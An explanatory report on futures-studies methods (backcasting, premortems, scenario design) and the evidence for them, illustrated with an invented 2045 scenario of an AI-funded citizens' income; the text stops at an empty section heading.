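# Foresight methods for imagining futures unlike the present, and what they do for scenarios about advanced AI

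## How images of the future stay close to the present, and how a method can be tested

Futures studies, or foresight, is the study of what people expect, want and fear from the future, together with methods for making those expectations explicit and more varied. Earlier writers preferred the names "futurology" and "futuristics", which were associated with an ambition to build mathematical tools for accurate prediction. The SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* attributes the retreat from that ambition to frequent failure. Military planners and companies have used scenarios since the 1950s, but few computer scientists used them until recently. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of them, and 20 of those appeared in 2022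 or later.

People who try to picture a distant future tend to describe their own society with some new machines in it, and many foresight methods are meant to correct this.

### Terms

An *image of the future* is a person's or group's idea of what a future world would be like, whether or not they think it likely. In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, Jim Dator argues that futures studies should study these images because "the future" does not exist and so cannot be studied. He adds that one person often holds several conflicting images at once, and that people act on their images.

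A *scenario* describes one possible future, or a path to it, without implying a probability. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, also separates scenarios from predictions and forecasts. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) draws a fuller definition from the planning literature, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future that belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives.

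A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that someone can later score. Dator uses the word more loosely. When he writes that futurists should "forecast" alternative futures, he means they should identify and examine them, and this report calls such futures scenarios. *Familiarity bias* is the tendency to fill an imagined future with the institutions, roles and habits of the present. *Advanced AI* means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or more.

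### A kitchen in 1999

In 1967 the appliance maker Philco-Ford marked its 75th anniversary with a short film, *1999 A.D.*, about a Californian family at the end of the century. Its predictions about technology hold up well, but the family's roles have hardly changed from 1967. The Public Domain Review's *Too Computerised?* lists the film's video chat, "fingertip shopping", electronic banking, home printer and device for sending handwritten notes anywhere in the world. The father is an astrophysicist. The mother, a part-time homemaker, checks his lunch order against the kitchen computer's calorie count and chooses goods on her console, and he pays for them on his. Half a century later, Quartz gave the film full marks for predicting home computing and home shopping, but observed that the film-makers could imagine a family on a video call and not a man getting his own sandwich. Gizmodo's *Computer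 May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)* describes the film as a prime example of dazzling technology combined with the gender norms of its own year.

Salesmanship may explain this example as much as a failure of imagination does, since Philco-Ford sold appliances and had reasons to show a familiar kind of customer. Still, ideas that could have led to a different guess were already available. Quartz points out that *The Feminine Mystique* had already argued that household machines left middle-class women free for other work.

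Research on memory suggests one reason the pattern is so common. *Spontaneous Activation of Event Details in Episodic Future Simulation* describes the leading hypothesis, that people imagine an event by retrieving remembered details and recombining them. In the word-cue studies that *Attention and working memory* reviews, participants who are given a word and asked to imagine something that might happen to them tend to place themselves among familiar settings and people. These studies concern people's own lives, so extending the findings to whole societies is an inference, though experiments on imagined creatures point to a similar tendency. The same review notes that people can sometimes imagine an event from general knowledge of a situation, without drawing on any particular memory, which leaves some room for remedies.

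People's positions, as well as their memories, shape the futures they imagine. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two 2024 essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Barkett's reading, futures in which other institutions lead AI development, or govern it differently, "are not argued against. They simply do not appear." Amodei's essay imagines human lifespans doubling and liberal democracy prevailing for good, a condition it calls "eternal 1991". As in *1999 A.D.*, but on a larger scale, technology changes while a present-day social order persists, although Amodei presents the political part as a hope. Barkett's close reading of the two essays cannot show whether they narrowed readers' own images of the future.

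Resemblance to the present is not an error in itself, but it is a bias when it enters an image of the future without anyone choosing it. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) sketches a utopia and a collapse for the Global South under advanced AI, then judges the most plausible outcome to be an intensified version of something close to present reality. The paper makes this claim openly, so critics can dispute it.

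### Three distances from the present

Sardar and Sweeney (2016), in *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times*, offer a rough scale for how far an imagined future has travelled.

The *extended present* covers the next five to ten years. It consists mainly of trends already under way, whose size and timing are more uncertain than their direction. More research reduces this uncertainty. Sardar and Sweeney's example is a magazine editor who boasted of predicting Apple's watch four years ahead, at a time when wearable computers were already an established trend.

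*Familiar futures* lie about ten to twenty years ahead. They feel familiar because people assemble them from projections, advertising, corporate visions and science-fiction films. Even the general direction of change is hard to state over this period, and some questions, such as what genetic engineering will do to the human body, can be answered only by waiting.

*Unthought futures* lie beyond twenty years. They are thinkable, but fall outside the framework people now use, and gathering more data within that framework does not help. Sardar and Sweeney hold that people can approach them only by questioning their own basic assumptions.

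The dates are flexible and the horizons overlap, so something unthought can already exist unnoticed in the extended present. The scale is therefore better for classifying a scenario's content than its date. For example, a robot uprising set in 2150 is a familiar future because films have long depicted it. It also shows that a scenario can be very unlike today and still be a stock image. This problem differs from familiarity bias and needs a different remedy.

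Sardar and Sweeney also distrust the demand that scenarios be plausible. They note that the word's Latin root means "worthy of applause", and argue that plausibility has more to do with what people accept now than with what comes later. The etymology proves little, but the practical worry is stronger, because a workshop that discards implausible drafts is judging them by the present standards it is meant to question. Yet a group that drops the requirement altogether has no filter left. Dator is well known for the maxim that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. He is less often quoted for adding that some ridiculous ideas deserve ridicule, and that the futurist must gather the evidence that makes a ridiculous idea believable.

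### The 2045 example

One invented scenario makes the methods easier to compare. In 2045, AI does nearly all office work. Companies sell the AI, governments tax those companies and pay citizens an income, and daily life is much as it is now.

Nobody offers this as a forecast, but it is not far from current proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) opens by warning that incremental policy updates will not be enough on the way to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper's ideas include a public wealth fund, seeded in part by AI companies, that would pay returns to American citizens. The Decoder also reports corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week among them. A finance minister of 1967 would have recognised all three kinds of instrument.

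The date puts the 2045 example near the border between familiar and unthought futures. Its content belongs mostly to the extended present, because it carries over at least five things without argument:

- **Employers.** Firms still exist as distinct organisations with owners and customers, though most of what their office staff did has gone to machines that any rival can also buy.
- **States.** Governments can still tax the companies that own the AI, which presumes that they remain the stronger party.
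- **Money.** Citizens receive an income and buy things with it. The investor Vinod Khosla, in an interview with Fortune, wondered why anyone would still focus on efficiency under extreme abundance; a similar doubt applies to prices.
- **Human voters.** The electorate consists of people, one vote each, and it keeps enough power to have the income paid after employers have stopped needing most of its labour.
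- **Human lifespans.** People age, retire and die on today's schedule, even though longer life is among the benefits that AI developers most often promise.

Any of these may well survive to 2045. Someone who considered all five and kept them would have a stronger picture of the future than someone who never noticed them, even though the two written pictures would be identical.

### What each method alters

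The methods change different parts of how people imagine the future. Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works back to the present. A premortem starts from a failure that the group treats as having already happened. With Dator's four generic futures, a group has to write several worlds of prescribed kinds. Causal layered analysis examines the worldview and metaphors that frame an issue, and a futures wheel traces the consequences of consequences. Weak signals (small early signs of change) and wild cards (unlikely events with large effects) add new material, as do deliberately strange scenarios. Extrapolation from social science bases its claims on established theory instead of the writer's intuition.

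| What changes | Method | A question it raises about the 2045 example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Backcasting | If this world is the goal, what had to be in place by 2040, and by 2035? |
| Starting point | Premortem | The citizens' income has collapsed. Why? |
| Variety required | Four generic futures | What do worlds of the other prescribed kinds look like? |
| Depth of questioning | Causal layered analysis | Which beliefs about work make a state income seem the natural answer? |
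| Length of the causal chain | Futures wheel | What follows from the end of office work, and what follows from that? |
| Raw material | Weak signals, wild cards | Which oddity of today, or which shock, has no place in this picture? |
| Raw material | Deliberately strange scenarios | What if most voters were copies of one AI? |
| Source of the claims | Social-science theory | What does economics imply about wages when workers can be copied? |

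These methods can also be sorted in other ways. In *Causal Layered Analysis*, Sohail Inayatullah (1998) treats backcasting and ordinary scenario work as horizontal, because they spread across alternatives, and causal layered analysis as vertical, because it goes deeper into one issue. Inayatullah recommends doing the vertical work before a group writes scenarios, so that the scenarios differ in kind. In practice, facilitators mix methods freely. For example, a wild card works well at the centre of a futures wheel.

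### Change of content and accuracy

Researchers can test a foresight method in two ways. They can look for a *change of content*, which is a measurable difference in what scenarios contain after people use the method, such as more variety across a set or fewer present-day institutions in each scenario. This can be tested in an afternoon by giving the method to one of two similar groups, then having raters count the employers, parliaments and banks in each group's scenarios without knowing which group used it. They can also measure *accuracy*, which is how well forecasts, or the checkable claims in a scenario, match what later happens. This requires claims specific enough to be proved wrong, and researchers must wait until the time those claims describe.

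The gadgets in *1999 A.D.* were fairly accurate, though its household barely differed from that of 1967. A scenario can just as easily depart far from the present and be inaccurate. A stranger future isn't necessarily more likely, even when the familiar one is probably wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five assumptions in the 2045 example independently has an 80% chance of still holding in that year. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that money has gone but the other four hold is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125.

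A set of scenarios is more likely to include what happens than any single scenario in it. Five scenarios that each drop a different assumption have a combined probability of about 41%, and adding the original brings the total to 74%. A group that wrote all six would be less likely to be surprised, even though none of its individual forecasts had improved. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reaches roughly the same conclusion about AI, that no tool reliably predicts where it will go but tools can widen the range of futures people consider. It also warns that popular fiction can fix attention on extreme or misleading stories, so a method that makes scenarios stranger may not make them more varied.

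Real assumptions are not independent. The fall of a state, for example, would probably destroy its currency too, which makes the remote worlds less improbable than one in 3,125. If each assumption had less than an even chance of surviving, the order would reverse and the strangest world would be the most likely. Dator maintains that what people consider "the most likely future" is often one of the least likely. If he means only that it is probably wrong, modest doubt about each assumption is enough to support him. His literal wording requires most of the assumptions to be more likely to fail than to last, which is a strong claim to make about states or money over twenty years.

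Many futurists would reject accuracy as a test of their work. Dator's first law is that nobody can predict the future, and IFTF's *A Methodological Interlude* describes that as the prevailing philosophy of the programme that Dator led in Hawaii. Inayatullah writes that the use of causal layered analysis is "not in predicting the future" but in opening room for alternatives. On this view, a scenario is an image that makes the present look odd, and nobody designed it to be judged by its accuracy. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, finds that scenario writers still neglect forecasting and have left it unclear whether they offer anything beyond plausible stories. This complaint has most force when somebody spends money or writes law on the basis of a scenario, because that decision implies a judgment about how probable the scenario is, even if nobody wrote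 it down.

The accuracy test is hard to run for advanced AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks past predictions whose outcomes are now known and against which a forecaster's confidence can be checked. Most direct evidence on accuracy therefore has to come from forecasting experiments on shorter-term, more ordinary questions. The study advises planners to use AI forecasts to help structure scenarios, and to beware of basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

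## Backcasting, or working back from a chosen future

A backcast starts from a chosen future, so its path need not continue any of today's trends. This makes backcasting an obvious method to try against familiarity bias. It addresses only half of the problem, though, because someone still has to choose the future, and that choice can reflect the same bias.

### Lovins's two energy paths

Backcasting grew out of a dispute about power stations. In the mid-1970s, most official projections had American energy use rising from about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year to between 130 and 170 by 2000. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) compared two fifty-year paths. The "hard" path extended recent policy and led to between 450 and 800 nuclear reactors by the end of the century. The "soft" path led to a country that ran almost entirely on renewable energy in 2025, and Lovins worked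 back from there. For that to happen, demand could not go much above 95 quads in 2000, so people had to get about twice as much use out of each unit of energy by soon after that date. Fossil fuels had to fill the gap in the meantime, through equipment that would still be useful afterwards. For example, a town that built hot-water tanks on the scale of a neighbourhood could heat them with a coal burner at first and solar collectors later, an advantage that someone planning only for the next decade would have had no reason to consider.

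Lovins accused conventional planners of "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". Planners project past demand forward, and utilities build plants to meet the projection. The plants absorb capital that could have paid for insulation or solar heating, and their owners then need customers for the power. Demand rises, so the forecast looks sound. The economist Herman Daly's *On Thinking About Energy In The Future* (1978) made a similar complaint that energy predictions had in practice become implicit planning. John Robinson, the Canadian researcher who turned Lovins's approach into a general method, built on the same idea that if demand depends largely on policy, a forecast that treats it as a fact of nature conceals a choice.

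The later record supports this argument only in part. The United States used a little under 100 quads in 2000, close to Lovins's figure and far below the official forecasts, so those forecasts did not fulfil themselves. They could steer money towards power stations, but people did not have to buy the power once the oil shocks had made energy expensive. Lovins's figures for renewable supply were much further off, and fossil fuels still provide most American energy. But the soft path was a proposal that nobody adopted in full, so this gap does not count against it as it would against a forecast.

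### Robinson's steps

Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and extended it in *Futures under glass* (1990) to environment and development problems, over periods of 20 to 100 years. The 1990 version has six steps: determine the objectives; specify goals, constraints and targets; describe the present system; specify the outside variables; analyse scenarios; and analyse impacts. The outside variables are things the group cannot control but must make assumptions about, such as population growth.

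An energy plan for the Danish region of Zealand, described in *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), shows how the steps fit together. It used a later variant of the method.

1. **Set the goal and its constraints.** By 2050 the region would run entirely on renewable energy from its own territory. It could not import biomass, and farmers would go on producing as much food as they did already.
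2. **Describe the present.** In 2008 the region's demand for energy was 96 petajoules, and oil was the largest source.
3. **Establish what the goal is up against.** Without intervention, demand would reach 187 petajoules in 2050. The region's own renewable resources came to 129.
4. **Describe the end state in enough detail to check it.** Efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75 petajoules, which made the goal possible on paper. The researchers then assigned each source to a use, allowed for losses in conversion, and still found a surplus of electricity.
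5. **Work back to decisions.** The researchers asked what had to change, and when, for the 2008 system to become the 2050 one. The region had little formal power over energy, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to act.

If the figures in the fourth step had not balanced, the group would have had to relax a constraint, find more savings or give up the goal, and then go through the steps again. The Zealand study also includes an ordinary forecast of 187 petajoules. A backcaster needs forecasts to find out how hard the goal is to reach, but doesn't have to adopt the forecast future as the goal.

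The fifth step is the easiest to fake. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that some projects work back from the future, while others sketch a path forward from the present with the end point in mind. A simple test for any published roadmap to a good future with advanced AI is to change the final scene and see whether the milestones of the first ten years change too. If they stay the same, the writer planned forward and added a destination.

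Backcasting can produce a chain of events that is implausible as a whole, even when each step seems necessary for the next. To guard against this, the futurist Andy Hines and colleagues worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility.

### The 2045 example, worked back twice

Suppose first that a group wants the 2045 example with the added constraint that the citizens' income must not stop in a bad year.

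In 2045 the payments arrive every month. By 2040 the tax on AI companies must already fund most of the budget, because office wages, and the income tax on them, have largely gone. That works only if the companies cannot move their profits abroad, so the main countries where they operate must have reached an agreement some years earlier. By 2035 those countries need a shared definition of what they are taxing. Parliaments probably have to pass the law before the need for it is obvious, while office workers still have jobs and can press for it by striking. A government that only responded to unemployment as it rose would act too late.

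The group next tests whether the plan is feasible, here with invented figures. Paying 50 million adults $20,000 a year costs $1 trillion. If AI companies make $2 trillion in profit, a 50% tax covers it. But companies selling similar AI will undercut one another, and if profits fall by half, the tax would have to take all the remaining profit. The group then switches to a tax on sales, since 20% of $5 trillion also raises $1 trillion. The companies will pass some of this tax on in their prices, so each adult needs a larger payment to buy the same things, and the group has to revise the plan again.

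This work is useful, but it doesn't change the picture of the future. Its results are also close to the taxes and public wealth fund that OpenAI has already proposed. It may not count as backcasting under the strict definition in *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024), which reserves the word for goals that require structural change and leaves other goals to ordinary planning.

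Now suppose the group wants a 2045 with no wage labour and no firms. The group has to say what replaces them, and settles on districts that own their machines in common. Residents ask for what they need, and an AI system divides up materials and computing time.

Working back from this goal gives different conditions. Before the last firms close, something else must be able to raise money for projects that may fail, sign contracts, and answer in court when a product injures someone. So by 2040 the districts need legal standing and a record of paying for their mistakes. Pension funds hold shares in these firms, so retired people need income from the districts before the shares lose their value. By 2035 a few districts must be supplying food or housing in this way, in competition with firms, or nobody will know whether it works. Somebody must also persuade or force the owners to sell. None of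 these conditions came up in the first run, because its goal included firms.

The second world is further from the present, and the path to it breaks with more of today's trends. But it still has courts, districts, residents who put in requests, and people who retire. The group removed the two things it thought to remove and kept the rest. Districts that share their machines are also an old utopian image, so the group may have replaced the present with something it had read about.

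Real backcasts also have familiar end states. Zealand in 2050 has new sources of energy but the same food output as in 2008. Lovins even presented familiarity as a benefit, promising that a society using a quarter as much energy per person could be "instantly recognizable" to a visitor from the 1960s. This was politically sensible, since readers who feared a return to peasant life would have rejected the plan. Backcasting lets people consider new paths to a future, but they may still choose a familiar end state, either deliberately or without noticing.

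Both runs also treat the rest of the world as fixed. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a European project on fresh water that varied it. Participants wrote four scenarios for Europe, agreed to treat them as beyond their control, and worked back from a desirable goal within each. Fifteen measures looked potentially effective in all four. Participants were somewhat less happy with the backcasting than with writing the scenarios, though only 13 of them filled in the questionnaire. In the 2045 example, the group could repeat the first run in a world where one country owns all the leading AI companies and see which of the original tax measures still look effective.

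### Changing who chooses the end

Early backcasts relied on experts to say what was desirable. Robinson later turned to what he called "second generation" backcasting, in which participants work out the desired future during the exercise. Its main trial was a five-year project on the region around Vancouver. Residents made choices in a computer model, looked at the future that resulted, judged how desirable it was, and revised their choices (Quist 2007, *Backcasting for a sustainable future*). Someone who wanted large houses, short journeys and untouched forest could see that the three were incompatible, and had to decide which mattered most.

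People may finish such an exercise wanting something they did not want at the start, which the first version of the method hardly allowed for. This is an improvement if people have not thought through their wishes. It does less about familiarity bias, because residents could reach only the futures that the model could compute. If a model of the 2045 example had settings for tax rates and working hours, no adjustment to them would produce a world without firms.

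Japanese researchers have tried "future design", in which some participants speak on behalf of generations not yet born. Timilsina, Kotani and Nakagawa (2020) suggest combining this method with backcasting and scenario planning, because it explicitly directs people to think about later generations as well as their own future.

The best-known laboratory test is *Negotiating with the future* (2017), by Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues. Small groups chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable one that left more for later groups. When one member was assigned to represent the later groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without such a member. This is a large effect on generosity, but the experiment didn't test imagination, because the experimenters had fixed both options in advance.

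Hara, Saijo and colleagues came closer in the town of Yahaba, where some residents discussed policy as themselves and others as people living there in 2060, and then the two groups negotiated. The participants did produce content, and the two groups had different priorities. But their task was to plan for a municipality, so any future they described would still include it. Representing the people of 2060 may change what a group cares about without changing which institutions it can imagine.

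### Experiments on planning backwards

Psychologists have tested the backward step alone, on a much smaller scale. People usually finish tasks later than they predict, and project managers often recommend planning backward from the deadline to correct this. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran what they describe as the first empirical test. They randomly assigned students to plan a task from last step to first, from first to last, or with no order specified, and then asked when they would finish. The table shows how long before the deadline students expected to finish, on average, in three of the four experiments.

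| Task | Students | Backward | Forward | No stated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| An imagined university paper, due in two weeks | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of the student's own | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |

In every experiment, people who planned backward expected to finish closer to the deadline. The fourth experiment also recorded when people actually finished, and there the backward planners' predictions were less over-optimistic.

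It is less clear why backward planning has this effect. In the first experiment, backward planners listed more steps and expected more obstacles, which fits the idea that planning in an unusual order interrupts people's tendency to imagine everything going smoothly. With real projects, neither difference was statistically reliable, yet the predictions still shifted. Backward planning may also make predictions more accurate without improving people's thinking, since anything that pushes predictions later will help when people are known to finish late. Nobody knows whether a group's dates for 2045 are too early or too late, so a similar shift could just as easily make them less accurate.

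In another set of experiments, reported in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, people who planned backwards were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure and had higher expectations of reaching their goal. These effects are welcome when a student is planning an essay, but working back from a world without firms could make a group think that world is more likely than it is.

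In all these tasks, people knew what the finished result would look like. A student knows what a finished paper is, for example, and is unsure only when it will be done. The experiments therefore tell us about the accuracy of predictions over days and weeks, but not about whether working backwards leads people to imagine a society less like the present.

### What became of the projects

Backcasting projects usually aim to change what people do, so another way to judge them is to check their effects years later. Quist looked for follow-up five to ten years after three Dutch projects on meat alternatives, household nutrition and the shared use of rural land. The projects on meat alternatives and land use led to substantial further activity, mostly on a small scale and at the edges of their industries, while the one on household nutrition led to little.

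So a backcast can have lasting effects, but completing one does not guarantee them. Quist had worked on two of the three projects and relied heavily on interviews with people involved, who may give a workshop more credit than it deserves. The study also lacked a comparison with similar groups that had met and made plans without working backwards. The method may have mattered less than having companies, officials and researchers spend months working together.

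In a later paper, *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, Pesch and Quist (2010) are more doubtful about how far the effects can spread. They ask who should take part in such projects and how what participants learn can reach the wider society, and conclude that backcasting does not deal with all of this satisfactorily. Reaching the wider society is harder when the goal is stranger. Thirty people who have spent three days working out how to live without firms may come to find the idea ordinary, but it also needs the consent of voters, judges and pension-holders who did not take part.

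## The premortem, or explaining a failure before it happens

A premortem starts from a plan, unlike backcasting, which starts from a goal. The group supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams. The name plays on the postmortem, in which doctors learn why a patient died, too late to help that patient.

### Klein's procedure

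Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a session that begins once the team has heard a briefing on the plan.

1. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They work alone, and include things they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group continues until it has recorded them all.
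4. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's earlier version, from 2003, was more theatrical. According to the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a total and embarrassing disaster but not its cause.

In an ordinary risk review, people can answer "nothing much" when asked what might go wrong. A premortem rules out that answer because the leader declares that the project has failed. In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for planners of military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project succeeded.

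### Certainty and permission

*Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* mentions the two common explanations of why a premortem might work. The exercise may free the imagination of people who know the project, and it may make doubts legitimate.

The first explanation depends on treating the outcome as certain. Psychologists use the term *prospective hindsight* for imagining that a future event has already happened. Gulf Times' *Hindsight, it's not just for past events* cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick's view that this helps because people find it easier to imagine detailed causes for one outcome than for several possible ones.

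The second is social. People who criticise a colleague's plan risk seeming disloyal, but in a premortem everybody has been told to criticise it. Patty McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class where Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

The difference matters for imagining an unfamiliar future. Permission brings out what people in the group already know, and Klein's cases fit this explanation well. The developers had their shortcut before the session began. In another case, an executive pointed out that a corporate review would come too soon for the team to prepare its business case, a problem nobody had raised in a 90-minute meeting. But permission cannot bring out an institution that nobody in the room has thought of. A premortem would reduce familiarity bias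 only if certainty about the failure made people think of something new.

### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one study in support of the method, *Back to the future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Klein, the study found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This claim is now the standard evidence for premortems.

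The study's experiments varied whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. The researchers counted the reasons people gave for the event, but didn't measure whether those reasons were correct. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 30% refers to the number of reasons, and that the researchers did not assess their quality. Certainty appears to have made the difference, because people explained past and future events in much the same way when both were equally uncertain. "Hindsight" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the effect.

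Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three more real dangers, or three that will never matter. Reasons for an imaginary event are also hard to judge, because there is no true cause to compare them with. To test them, a researcher would need a real case whose outcome the participants did not know.

The 1989 study's finding was about how many explanations people produce, but a later paper presents it as a finding about how well they predict. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (Salgin, Calzo and colleagues, 2026) states that the study improved the accuracy of identifying future *outcomes* by 30%.

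### What later experiments measured

Most later experiments have measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

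Both results are hard to interpret because nobody carried out the plan. We can't tell whether it deserved less confidence, or whether the solutions would have worked and so justified the later recovery. The act of explaining a failure may also have lowered confidence. Hirt describes a consistent finding that people judge a hypothetical outcome more likely after explaining it, so a team that has spent an hour explaining a failure might expect one even if its plan is excellent.

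The number of reasons a group tries to list may also affect its judgment. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. The students' judgments depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. So a group that struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure may take that difficulty as a sign that the plan is sound.

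In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. They gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password. Confidence in the plan fell more among students who imagined that it had failed completely than among those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. Imagining success did not differ reliably from doing the unrelated task, which is some evidence that explaining an outcome does not always make people expect it. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, with no significant difference in confidence. These students did not risk offending a manager, so permission to dissent probably explains little of the effect. Permission may still matter in companies, where people do have managers, and 43 students are too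 few to rule out a moderate difference between working alone and in a group.

One experiment came closer to measuring correctness. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, put them in teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers could check whether teams found the severe problems that the original planners had missed. Collins reports that premortem teams were better at finding them. A panel that did not know which technique each team had used also credited the premortem teams with more risks that were both creative and plausible. This is much better evidence for the method than the 30% claim, but it comes from a single engineering case, and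 the missed problems were ones that experienced engineers could recognise, in an organisation like their own.

### Who gets the blame

A premortem can also produce a biased list of causes. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then gave at least two reasons for an imagined failure, some for an imagined success (a "preparade"), and some for an outcome the instructions left open, while others did no exercise.

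The premortem lowered people's confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame something outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. The researchers found no difference in whether people then tried to improve their results, such as by looking up more information or changing a prediction.

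Blaming outside causes is sometimes justified, because someone predicting a basketball series can't control whether a player injures a knee. It is less justified for a health goal, which depends more on the person's own behavior. In a premortem of a public policy, blaming outside causes would give ministers a list of hostile governments and greedy companies, with little about flaws in how the law was drafted.

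One remedy is to ask people who did not write the plan to imagine its failure. Salgin and colleagues tried this at a community health centre in San Diego, where one panel designed a procedure for helping patients stop smoking. A separate panel of seven staff who would have to carry it out then imagined that it had failed. The staff identified 28 distinct possible failures and 19 solutions, 16 of which went into the final version. The study had no comparison group, and the centre has yet to show that the procedure works.

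Teams do not always fix the problems they find in a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year of making video games. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. Practitioners tend to be more enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site, and credits the technique with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks, though the game teams also identified many risks and still rarely simplified their designs.

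### The citizens' income collapses

Suppose that it is now 2050 and the income scheme from the 2045 example has collapsed. A tax official, a landlord, an engineer, a nurse and a pensioner each write down why, and then read out their reasons:

- Rents rose by as much as the payments, so people with no other income could not afford to live on them.
- The tax office relied on AI bought from the companies it was taxing, and the system overlooked much of what they owed.
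- Criminals used AI to invent four million citizens and collected their payments.
- A party won the 2048 election by promising to double the income, then printed the money to pay for it.
- Nurses and builders, who still had to work, stopped supporting a scheme that paid their neighbours almost as much as they earned.

None of these causes came up when the group worked backwards from the same scheme, because it was asking what the scheme required and thought mostly about taxes and treaties. The premortem added them to the scenario, and it also leads to specific repairs. The government could build more housing, have its tax software audited independently, and check identities in person.

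The group can roughly estimate the size of some of these causes. At $20,000 each, the invented citizens cost $80 billion a year, or 8% of a scheme that pays out $1 trillion. That would be a scandal, but it would probably not bring down the scheme by itself. If the scheme has a 20% chance of failing, and rising rents account for 30% of that chance, then the chance that rents will ruin it is 6%. The list of reasons may help the group estimate the 30%, but the group has to get the 20% from somewhere else, because a premortem begins by assuming failure.

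The world of 2050 is otherwise the same as it was in 2045, with landlords, elections, a tax office and companies that owe it money. All five assumptions that the original picture carried over from the present are still in place, even though the picture itself has failed.

The pensioner could write that the state itself disappeared, but the last step of Klein's procedure discourages that answer. The person reviewing the list wants ways to strengthen the plan, and no clause in a tax law will help if there is no government to enforce it. The word "failed" also excludes harmless reasons for the payments to end. If food and housing were free by 2050, the payments might end because nobody needed them, and few people would think to list that as a failure.

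A facilitator could change the first step and announce only that the scheme no longer exists, or that one of the five assumptions stopped holding in 2047. This would push people to imagine futures less like the present, though their answers would still need checking. Suppose someone writes that people stopped dying of old age. Even if nobody died of any cause and 600,000 people came of age each year, the number of adults would grow from 50 million in 2045 to 53 million in 2050, and the bill would rise from $1 trillion to only $1.06 trillion.

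Familiar causes may also be the right ones. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, reports that recent failures in governing AI often resemble older ones in cybersecurity, public health, export controls and finance. For most of the recent events it covers, the closest precedent dates from before 2019. It is therefore sensible to test an AI law that takes effect next year with a premortem that draws on people's experience of ordinary policy failures. The evidence for using the same method to think about 2050 is weaker, because all of these failures happened while states, firms and human officials were still in charge.

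### Premortems of AI plans

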